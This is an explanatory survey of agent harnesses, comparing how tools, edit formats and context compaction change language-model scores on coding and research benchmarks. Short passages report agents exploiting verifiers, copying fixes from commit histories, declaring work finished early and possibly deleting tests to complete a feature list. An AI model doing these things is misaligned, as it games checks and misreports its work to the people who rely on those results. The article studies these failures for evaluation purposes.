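# Agent Harnesses and the Latent Capabilities of Language Models

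## What is an agent harness, and what does it mean to elicit a latent ability?

An agent harness is the software around a language model that builds the model's input, runs the actions the model requests, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. Many papers call it a "scaffold". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the parts of a harness as "the loop, tools, context management, and guardrails". The same model can score very differently in different harnesses, so anyone who tests models has to ask how much of a model's ability a given test brings out.

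A language model on its own takes in text, returns text and stops. It can propose a fix for a faulty program, but it cannot open the program's files, run the program or check whether the fix worked. A harness connects the model to the tools it needs to do these things. The model and harness together make an agent, which Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write as the pair ⟨M, H⟩ in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

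Claude Code and Codex appear often in this research. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs in a terminal and can read files, edit them and execute commands. Codex is OpenAI's family of software agents, whose command-line version is open source. Companies sell the model and harness as one product, but the two are fairly easy to separate. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports tests of Claude Code connected to qwen3.7-plus, a model from the Chinese Qwen series.

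### One coding task, step by step

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the example of a programmer who types "fix the failing tests". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes what a harness does at each step of such a job.

Codex first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions for the particular model, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user keeps on file, the current directory, and finally the request itself. The harness designer has already made several decisions by this point, including which tools to define, and the model effectively can't use a tool that the prompt leaves out.

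The model's first reply is a request to run the test suite. The reply is only text, so nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness recognises the text as a tool call, runs the command and adds the output to the prompt. This step involves other decisions, including whether to ask the programmer first, how long the command may run, how much of a long output to pass on and what to do if the request is garbled. If the harness cut the output off just before the error message, the model would lack the information it needs to find the fault.

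The model keeps no memory of the first call, so for the second, Codex sends the whole record again with the test output at the end. The model then issues tool calls, one at a time, to search the source files, read one of them, and make an edit. Each result makes the next prompt longer, but Codex keeps the old prompt unchanged at the beginning, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. After the edit, the model issues a call to run the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a message that describes the fix and contains no tool call. Codex treats a message without a tool call as the signal to stop and returns control to the programmer.

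The designer of a harness also chooses how a run ends. Codex lets the model judge when the work is complete. Another harness might run the tests itself and send the model back to work if any failed, or it might end the run after a fixed number of steps. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) used a limit of 50 steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts building the context, invoking tools, parsing, retrying, summarising and stopping as harness decisions, and points out that scores are usually published with the model's name but without these details.

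Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six runtime responsibilities. For coding agents four parts cover most of the ground:

- **Tools** are the functions that the model can ask the harness to run, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web search.
- **Context management** deals with the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. When a run outgrows it, both Codex and Claude Code resort to compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear in the process.
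- **Verification** is the checking of candidate answers. The verifier may be a test suite, a proof checker or another model call.
- **Subagents** are separate model runs, each with its own context, to which a main agent hands part of a task. In Claude Code the main agent gets back only a summary.

### The reason-and-act loop

The basic loop dates from October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a model should alternate between reasoning in words and acting. At step t, the agent chooses its next action based on the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), the record of all observations o and actions a so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", does not change the outside world or produce an observation, but it joins the context, so later steps can build on it.

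To test the idea, Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B model a few worked examples and three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several Wikipedia passages, the model answered 27.4% of questions correctly with both thoughts and actions, and 25.7% with actions alone. On FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%.

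These are small gains, and on HotpotQA the model did better (29.4%) when it reasoned without access to Wikipedia. A hand check of 200 runs traced this to faulty reasoning, which caused 47% of the ReAct failures but only 16% of the reasoning-only failures. In a common pattern, the ReAct model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Invented facts, however, caused 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of the ReAct failures. A harness can therefore worsen some of a model's weaknesses while correcting others.

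*ReAct* also reported large gains on ALFWorld, a text-based game, but their cause is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems, and argues that interleaving thought and action contributed nothing. This is a serious objection to the 2022 prompting method, but it probably matters less for today's agents because developers now train models to use tools. For example, McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks.

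Models needed that improvement before the loop became useful for long jobs. McAteer recalls AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which in spring 2023 gave models full autonomy and mostly failed. Errors compounded over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Claude Code, released in February 2025, gave models the loop again, with a command line and permission rules, and by then they could use it.

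Researchers now usually use a plain loop of this kind as the baseline against which they compare more elaborate harnesses. For example, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) starts from Terminus 2, an agent that sends keystrokes to a terminal in a ReAct-style loop, and leaves its code unchanged so that the starting point is fair and reproducible.

### The benchmarks and what their scores count

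Four benchmarks supply much of the evidence on harnesses.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent must change the code to pass tests it never sees. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro follows the same scheme with 1,865 harder problems from 41 code repositories, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. Terminal-Bench sets command-line jobs such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 of these jobs, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each as an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) asks 466 questions that people find simple but tedious, such as the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on a US government website, and accepts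 only one short answer to each.

The usual score on all four is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) contrasts it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which is never lower and often much higher. *LongHorizon-Harness* averages three runs per task on Terminal-Bench, which gives a steadier estimate of pass@1. Pass@3 would instead count a task as solved if any of the three runs solved it.

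### Elicited ability, latent ability and the gap

Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M in harness H. The notation is useful mainly because it makes it hard to forget that a score describes the model and harness together, not the model alone. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task. The performance measured with a given harness, prompt and budget is the model's elicited ability, which is what B(M, H) records if the prompt and the budget count as part of H. Latent ability is the best performance the model could reach with its weights unchanged, under a stated budget and stated limits on outside help. If 𝓗 is the set of all harnesses that respect those limits, then

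L(M) = the maximum of B(M, H) over every H in 𝓗

and the elicitation gap of a particular harness is the difference L(M) − B(M, H) on the same tasks.

Without the limits in this definition, a harness could contain the answer key or pass every question to a human expert, and every model would have a latent ability of 100%. It is debatable at what point a harness stops helping the model and starts doing the task for it.

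Because L(M) is the maximum score across permitted harnesses, the score from any one of them is a lower bound on latent ability. If both harnesses in the Opus example are permitted, the model's latent ability on SWE-bench Pro is at least 55.4%, and the gap for the standardised harness is at least 9.5 points. Nobody can try every harness, so researchers can only estimate L(M), for example by searching for better harnesses and seeing where the gains level off.

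The lower bound holds for true average scores, but measured scores vary around them. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* reports that GPT-5.5 with Terminus 2 solved 21 of 36 development tasks, or 58.3%. If those 36 tasks are a random sample of such work, the standard error is about eight percentage points. Picking the best of many harnesses on so few tasks would favor lucky ones, which is one reason to hold out tasks that play no part in designing or tuning the harness, as that study did with 53 tasks.

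The bound also holds only if the agent earned its score without cheating, and agents sometimes cheat. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, agents tried to exploit the environment or the verifier in 13.8% of runs. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

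Memorised answers are a subtler case because they are stored in the model's weights. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. A model that recalls a fix has a real ability to pass that test, but its score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar bug.

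Faulty tests can raise or lower a score. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct work. Such flaws lower the score, so it is still a valid lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and some because they check so little that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. SWE-bench Pro scores still help to compare harnesses, but they are unreliable as absolute measures of ability.

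### Why the gap matters for safety

Developers use capability tests to decide what they can release. OpenAI gives its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, as one example of where the results matter. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it can complete more than half of a set of harmful tasks. The evaluators run the model in a simple harness, measure 46%, and approve it. A user then runs the same weights in a better harness and gets 55%. The evaluators measured B(M, H) correctly, but the decision depended on L(M). A legitimate high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score shows that it lacks the ability only if the evaluators have reason to think the gap between B(M, H) and L(M) is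 small.

Even careful evaluators can fail to elicit everything a model can do. Anthropic writes that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own", and those assumptions become outdated as models improve, so a harness that suited last year's model may hold back this year's. Outside users also have more time, since an evaluation before release may last a few weeks, while users can keep improving their harnesses for as long as the model is available. But even a determined attacker has limited money and expertise, and a test that assumed otherwise would rule out releasing almost any capable model. The latent ability that matters for a release decision is what a realistic misuser could elicit with the budget and outside help they could obtain, and evaluators have to state their assumptions about both.

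## How do tools and their design change what a model can do?

Most obviously, a tool can give a model information it lacks. However well a model reasons, it can't know what is in a private code repository without looking. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) reports scores for two ways of fixing bugs with GPT-4 Turbo. In one, a keyword search picked out files that seemed relevant to the bug report, and the model had to write a fix from those alone. It solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. In the other, the model could explore the repository through a command line, and it solved 11.0%. The command line also let the model run code, so better information explains only part of the gain.

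Some tools give exact answers where a model working alone would be unreliable. A model that counts open bug reports by reading through hundreds of reports will probably miscount, while a database query counts them correctly every time. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Ankur Goyal, 2026) compared agents on questions about GitHub issues and proposed code changes. An agent that could query the data in SQL, the standard database language, answered every question correctly. An agent that searched the same data as files with bash, a command-line language, got 52.7% right, cost over six times as much and took nearly nine times as long. Goyal works for Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating AI systems.

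A tool can also give a model feedback on its actions. GPT-4 Turbo often began a SWE-agent run by writing a short script to reproduce the bug, and from the fifth turn onward it mostly alternated between editing code and running it. Each time it ran the code, it got evidence of whether the last edit had worked.

A well-designed tool also makes an action less likely to fail once the model has chosen it. This accounts for some of the largest gains researchers have measured, even though it adds nothing to the model's knowledge or judgement.

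### How small failures compound

As in the earlier 20-step example, an agent that can't recover from mistakes completes n steps with probability p^n, where p is its chance of getting each step right. Such an agent completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time if it is 99% reliable per step, but 90% of the time if it is 99.9% reliable. A test of single steps would show a difference of only 0.9 percentage points between the two.

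Real agents can recover from some failures. If each step fails with probability f and the agent repairs a fraction r of its failures, its chance of completing n steps becomes (1 − f(1 − r))^n. An agent that fails on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those failures succeeds as often as one that fails on 0.1% and repairs none. A tool designer can therefore help by preventing errors or by making them easy to notice and undo.

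Both formulas assume that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, but this looks wrong for file edits. In SWE-agent runs, 90.5% of attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after one failed edit. Some of the drop may be because difficult edits tend to fail repeatedly. Still, Yang and colleagues attribute 23.4% of the unsolved tasks they analysed to cascades of failed edits.

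### An interface built for a model

Early coding agents mostly worked through software made for people, such as the Linux command line. To change several lines of a file there, a model had to rewrite the whole file or compose an awkward substitution command, and neither method confirmed what had changed. Yang and colleagues at Princeton treated the model as a new kind of user with its own needs. They read runs on a few development tasks, noted where the model had trouble, and redesigned the commands.

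The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The edit command took a first line, a last line and the replacement text, then immediately showed the changed file. Each edit went through a linter, a program that checks code for errors such as bad indentation. If an edit introduced a serious error, the harness discarded it, showed the error and prompted the model to try again. Searches returned at most 50 results, and the harness prompted the model to narrow any search that matched more.

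Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time and reran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Viewer displays 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer displays the whole file | 12.7% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results displayed one at a time | 12.0% |
| Command line only | 11.0% |

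The model did worse with a search tool that displayed matches one at a time, as many text editors do for people, than with no search command at all. It tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window, whereas a person stops when they have seen enough.

With 300 tasks, the standard error on a score of 18% is about two percentage points. The agent solved 23 fewer tasks without the edit command, which is hard to attribute to chance. It solved nine fewer without the linter, which could be partly noise. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points over the command line is also somewhat inflated, because it compares an agent with a worked demonstration in its prompt to one without. The gain is 7.0 points if both have the demonstration and 9.0 points if neither does.

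A few months later, *Agentless* (2024) introduced a harness that sets the order of work instead of letting the model choose what to do next: locate the faulty code, write a repair, validate the patch. It solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time. On SWE-bench Verified, *UTBoost* (2025) lists the same version of GPT-4o at 23.2% with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless 1.5. Stricter tests lowered the scores to 22.4% and 38.4%, so lenient grading doesn't explain the gap.

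A likely explanation is that GPT-4o was better at individual coding steps than at deciding which step to take, and a fixed sequence removed the decisions it often got wrong. In tests for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*) similarly found that some models often failed to call SWE-agent's tools correctly, which ended the attempt. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in their harness, while DeepSeek, which sells access to the model, reported 57.6% with Agentless. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the tools, because Agentless also checks patches before it submits one.

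### Changing only the edit tool

Can Bölük, in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026), ran a much narrower comparison. Bölük, a security researcher, changed only the edit tool in an open-source harness that he maintains as a hobby, and tried three formats:

- **Patch**, which Codex uses, requires the model to write a block of additions and deletions under strict formatting rules.
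- **String replacement**, which Claude Code uses, requires the model to reproduce the old text exactly, including every space, and then supply the new text.
- **Hashline**, Bölük's own design, attaches a tag of two or three characters to every line the model reads. The model names the tags of the lines it wants to change. If the file has changed in the meantime the tags should no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit.

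Bölük created the test tasks by inserting small bugs, such as a flipped true/false value or a missing early return, into files from React, a popular web-programming library. Each model (15 in total according to the title, 16 according to the text) attempted 180 of these tasks three times. The patch format did worst for nearly every model, and hashline matched or beat string replacement for most. Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with hashline, so an evaluator who had tested it only with patches would have estimated its ability at about a tenth of what it could do.

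I would not expect a jump that large on ordinary programming work.

The task descriptions nearly state the fix, so models can get little wrong except the edit itself. Bölük also designed both the benchmark and the winning format. Stronger models had less to gain. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, five points above its best result with an existing format.

A good edit format also doesn't help a model that can't write it. Bölük cites results from Aider, another open-source coding tool, where changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5, which often wrote malformed edits in the better format, scored only 19%.

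### The intent-execution gap

*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, an undated article that appears to come from Amazon, calls this kind of failure the "intent-execution gap", a mismatch between what the model intends and what the harness does. The term also covers cases where the model misinterprets what the harness did.

Suppose a model edits code by sending the old text and the new text, and the line it needs to correct also occurs in four other places. A naive editor replaces all five, and the model continues with four new bugs in the code. The article recommends that the harness reject the edit and require more of the surrounding text until only one place matches. Short fragments cause similar trouble because they can also appear inside comments or unrelated expressions, so the harness should require whole lines or a longer passage.

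After a successful edit, the harness should return a diff, which lists exactly which lines changed, instead of just "edit succeeded". The diff would expose a wrong edit, but only after it had been made. The model would then need extra steps to fix it, and the record of the mistake would still take up room in its context.

The article also describes preferences that differ between model families, probably because of training. GPT models do best with the patch format that did badly with other models in Bölük's test. Grok 4.20 made incorrect calls when one tool handled both viewing and editing, and improved when the harness provided a separate tool for each. Line numbers helped most models but hindered Grok. Telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls led them to check their assumptions, while Gemini and Grok models made pointless calls to reach the number. A fixed set of tools may therefore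 put some models at a disadvantage, which is a problem when it is used to rank them.

Amazon sells model access and agent software. The article presents its harness's benchmark scores as support for the whole approach but doesn't measure each fix's effect separately. SWE-agent's ablations are older but provide better evidence of the size of any one effect.

### How many tools does an agent need?

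Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The published code for the old version lists 17 tools, including ones for searching the catalogue of tables, planning queries and checking syntax. The new version has two tools, one that runs shell commands over the files that document the data and one that runs SQL. Both versions used Claude Opus 4.5. The old agent answered four of five test questions and took 275 seconds on average, while the new one answered all five and averaged 77 seconds.

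Five questions are far too few to establish a success rate, and Vercel sells the components it used to build the new agent. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Vercel says the old agent averaged about 12 steps but took 100 in its worst run, which is impossible if the average covers five runs including that one. Vercel also warns that the simple design worked only because its data files were already well documented.

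With bash alone, Goyal's agent got barely half the questions right, a result Vercel invited Goyal to publish on its blog. Vercel's agent kept its SQL tool, so the two seemingly contradictory tests are compatible if a shell is good for finding things and a database query is better for counting them. With both tools, Goyal's agent answered everything correctly but used roughly twice as many tokens as with SQL alone.

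*SWE-Edit* (2026) describes a shell plus a string-replacement editor as current best practice for coding, and proposes handing viewing and editing to subagents. The SWE-bench team uses an even simpler setup, mini-SWE-agent, to compare models on equal terms. It is a plain ReAct loop with bash as its only tool. Guo and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in another harness. For two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent scored 8 to 11 points lower.

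So for at least one strong model, specialised tools added little on this benchmark. But most of the tasks are short. Brand and Denain report that annotators thought an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of them in under an hour. A small loss of reliability per step would do more harm on longer tasks. There is also some evidence that harness improvements helped on this benchmark. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly after a major harness upgrade, although it also revised its version of the benchmark.

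### When new tools make an agent worse

Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether unneeded tools harm an agent's performance. They work at Salesforce, which sells agent software, and at two universities. In *EvoHarnessBench*, they enlarged a harness in stages while keeping the model the same. Their 802 tasks come from two existing benchmarks, one of business workflows and one of varied professional software work. They added the most commonly needed tools first and introduced each task at the first stage that offered everything it required. The agent then attempted the task again at later stages. By the last stage, an average of 89% of the available tools were unnecessary for the task.

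The researchers ran the same test with skills, which are written procedures that an agent can look up, and with specialist agents to which a lead agent delegates work. Let P(i,i) be the pass rate on the tasks introduced at stage i when they first appear, and P(T,i) the pass rate on those tasks at the final stage T. The average of P(T,i) − P(i,i), weighted by the number of tasks, measures the effect and is negative if the pass rate has fallen overall. Ke and colleagues call such a fall "harness-induced forgetting", although the model's weights don't change and the tools it used before are still available.

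The largest relative losses were 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents, though an overview chart in the same paper gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%. The 34.7% figure is weak evidence because it reflects a loss of only one or two tasks, on a benchmark where the system passed only about 4% to 5% of tasks.

On the business tasks, Ke and colleagues found that the lead agent sometimes stopped calling a specialist that it had used successfully before. This happened more often than the lead agent being distracted by newly added agents and sending them work they couldn't do.

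Skills had little effect, possibly because the agents seldom looked at them. Even when the harness offered only relevant skills, systems based on GPT-5 invoked almost none of them, while Claude Code invoked 15% and Codex with GPT-5.5 invoked 82%.

For ordinary tools, a large catalogue helped overall. On the business tasks, a GPT-5 agent passed 26.0% with only the tools that the benchmark listed as necessary and 30.2% with the full catalogue, so some unlisted tools were evidently useful too. The agent used nearly three times as many tokens with the full catalogue. More information about tools could still lower the pass rate. An agent that kept notes on lessons from earlier tasks passed 36.9%, but only 30.3% when the notes also described the tools.

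In the notation used earlier, adding a tool can lower B(M, H) but can't lower L(M), because the harness without that tool is still permitted. An evaluator trying to elicit as much capability as possible therefore has to test smaller sets of tools as well as larger ones.

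## How does managing the context let a model work for longer?

The harness adds every tool result to the record it sends to the model at the next step, so a long run gradually fills the context window. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured what takes up the space for an agent built on the model GLM-5.1. Tool results accounted for 56% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and tool calls for another 28%. When the window is full, the harness has to remove something before the model can take another step.

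Most coding sessions end before then. *TraceLab* (2026) reports at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, with 4.5% for Claude and 18.4% for Codex, which has a shorter context window. But the sessions that needed compaction had 3.7 on average, and about one in a hundred of these had 33 or more.

### Why long runs go wrong

A model's performance usually drops well before its context window is full, which researchers call "context rot". *CORVUS* (2026) cites evidence that models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt, and that a longer input can lower accuracy even when the model retrieves every fact it needs.

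The decline begins earlier on some tasks than on others. Leading models can reliably find one phrase in a million tokens of unrelated text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, on tasks that depend on much more of the input. It scored 44.0% with about 131,000 tokens on OOLONG, a benchmark where the answer depends on almost every line. On OOLONG-Pairs, where it had to compare nearly every pair of entries, it scored 0.1% with 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window.

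Agents also tend to stop too early. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four open-weight models on three benchmarks of web and document research. Accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer. Short failed runs tended to end in a confident wrong answer, while in long failed runs the model mostly gave up or submitted a wrong answer it described as unconfirmed. GLM-4.7 gave up or submitted an unconfirmed wrong answer in 58.2% of its runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. It made fewer than 28 tool calls on average, although the harness allowed 100 turns, and it never ran out of turns or context.

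Hard questions lead to both long runs and failures, so the raw decline overstates the effect of length. Xia and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model answered correctly in at least 80% of its attempts. In the few failures on these questions, models still commonly gave up or gave unconfirmed answers. They also had another model label each step as progress or struggle. Runs with more struggle ended in these two ways more often than other runs of similar length, and longer runs did so more often than shorter runs with a similar share of struggle. Asking the model to keep searching had almost no effect, with GLM-4.7's rate falling from 58.2% to 57.8%.

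*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps rather than context length. It compares normal runs of up to 32 steps with runs whose context was padded or compressed. Both changes lowered the success rate, but only compression made it fall faster as tasks got longer. By the paper's estimates, if an agent completes a task 80% of the time, doubling the number of steps lowers that to about 72% in a normal run and 67% with a compressed context. These results fit the earlier arithmetic of compounding errors. They also suggest that removing context hurts performance, although runs this short probably leave most of the context window empty, so compression had little chance to help.

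### Compaction

Harnesses usually compact the context when it reaches a set size, by having the model summarize it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that discarded information doesn't reach the model for the rest of the session. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what information will be needed later in the session. Suppose an agent fixes ten bugs and notices that one configuration file has a misleading name. The summary will probably list the ten fixes and omit the misleading name, which may matter for the eleventh bug.

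Nguyen and colleagues describe a less obvious danger, which is that when a summary is mostly right, the model tends to proceed as if it were complete and doesn't reopen the files it needs. Each new summary also condenses the previous one, so errors accumulate. Some harnesses try to limit the damage by telling the model about the state of its memory. After a compaction, Claude Code tells the model that the latest messages are verbatim and that the summary may be out of date, and it points to the full transcript.

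CliffCompaction avoids summaries altogether. At a set threshold it deletes tool results longer than 500 characters and cuts each tool call to its name and main arguments, so the model can repeat a call if it needs the result again. It trims the model's reasoning to 300 characters per turn, and keeps the task description and the most recent turns in full. At the next compaction it discards whatever survived the previous one. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with summaries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the open-weight model Kimi K2.6:

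| Context limit | Summaries: tasks solved (cost per task) | CliffCompaction: tasks solved (cost per task) |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4% ($0.24) | 61.4% ($0.24) |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5% ($0.26) | 61.4% ($0.19) |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% ($0.60) | 50.0% ($0.25) |

Without compaction, the agent solved 59.2% of tasks at a cost of $0.40. With compaction at 16,000 tokens, deleting text beat summarising by about six points and cost less than half as much as not compacting. Deleting also scored slightly higher than not compacting, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Both methods did much worse at 8,000 tokens, and summarising so frequently cost more than not compacting. Each compaction also stops the provider from reusing earlier computation, and for these models new input costs five to six times as much as reused input.

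The same method kept an agent productive over sessions of more than a million tokens. On KernelBench, where agents speed up code for graphics chips, the speed-up rose from 2.23x after 200 steps to 3.58x after 400.

Summaries helped in the research tasks that Xia and colleagues studied, mainly because the agents kept going. Summarizing the context each time it reached a set length raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 49.0%. The model now gave up in only 1.4% of runs, but it ran out of turns or context in 41.6%. It also made more than twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain came from doing more work. On benchmarks where models gave up less often, the researchers could match or beat context management by using the same number of tool calls across several independent runs and ignoring those that ended in doubt.

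### Notes and progress files

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reports that compaction wasn't enough for Claude Opus 4.5 to build a production-quality copy of the claude.ai website from a short request. The agent tended to try to build the whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent would see that some features worked and declare the job done.

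Anthropic's solution was to keep the project's state on disk. A set-up agent runs first, with its own prompt. It expands the request into a list of over 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marks every feature as failing. It also writes a script that sets up the environment, starts a progress file and makes a first commit in Git, which stores successive versions of the code.

Every later session starts with an empty context. In its prompting guide, Anthropic recommends that the new agent read the progress file, the list of tests and the Git history, then check that the basic functions still work. The agent picks one feature, builds it, updates the notes and leaves the code ready for another developer to take over. Anthropic also suggests warning the agent that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, since it could otherwise complete the list by removing tests from it. AI Engineer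 (2026), in an account of a talk by Anthropic staff, adds that the feature list is written in JSON, a structured format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it.

The list makes it harder for an agent to declare the project finished too early, and working on one feature at a time leaves less half-finished code behind. But a new agent inherits only what its predecessor wrote down. It may see that the login page works but not know that its predecessor tried a simpler design and found a security hole in it. Each session also uses tokens to reread the notes and check the application, and if the set-up agent misunderstood the request, every later agent works from the wrong list. Anthropic describes its experience with this design but doesn't report a controlled comparison, so it's hard to tell how much each part contributes.

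### Fetching only what the model needs

Summaries and notes both require deciding in advance which information will matter. A harness can instead store everything outside the context window and let the model fetch parts of it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a permanent log of every event in a session. The harness can still shorten what the model sees, but the agent can later reread any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action.

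An agent can also filter information before it enters the context, by writing code that returns only the relevant parts of a tool's output. Anthropic reports that this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp from 45.3% to 61.6%. Standing instructions also take up space in the context. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

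Recursive Language Models (RLMs) apply the same idea to the user's input. The harness stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its first few lines and how to access it. The model writes code to search the text or split it up. That code can call a language model on any piece, including in a loop over thousands of pieces, and store the answers in new variables. Only a shortened version of what the code prints goes into the main model's context. When the model puts its answer in a designated variable, the harness returns it.

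Zhang, Kraska and Khattab compared this design with several others, using GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the code:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without model calls in its code | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
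| RLM with model calls in its code | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On the largest inputs, nearly all of the gain came from moving the text out of the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the RLM once it could read the documents from a file. The model calls mattered more on the other two tasks, adding 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs. OOLONG has only 50 tasks, so the RLM's lead over the bare model there could be partly luck. The compaction results may also be too low, because the researchers saved money by using the much weaker GPT-5-nano for the summaries.

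The main model in an RLM doesn't read the whole text directly, so it has to find a good way to divide the input before it knows what is there. If its code separates two passages that make sense only together, no call will connect them. The approach also requires the model to write reliable code. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and its OOLONG score fell from 48.0% to 26.0% when its calls could start RLMs of their own. It also made thousands of calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its prompt. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, links deeper recursion to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and long delays. The RLM consistently beat GPT-5 alone only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens.

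### Handing the work to a fresh agent

A harness can also end a session and give a new agent the workspace and a summary of what has happened and what to do next. Anthropic adopted such resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, a tendency the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't solve the problem, since the same agent continued with a shortened history. Resets solved it, but they add cost, delay and complexity, and the new agent struggles if the summary or workspace leaves out something important.

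Opus 4.5 showed little of this tendency, so Anthropic removed the resets and went back to compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped making the agent work on one feature at a time. In one demonstration, the agent then worked coherently for over two hours on a music-production program.

### Efficiency and propensity

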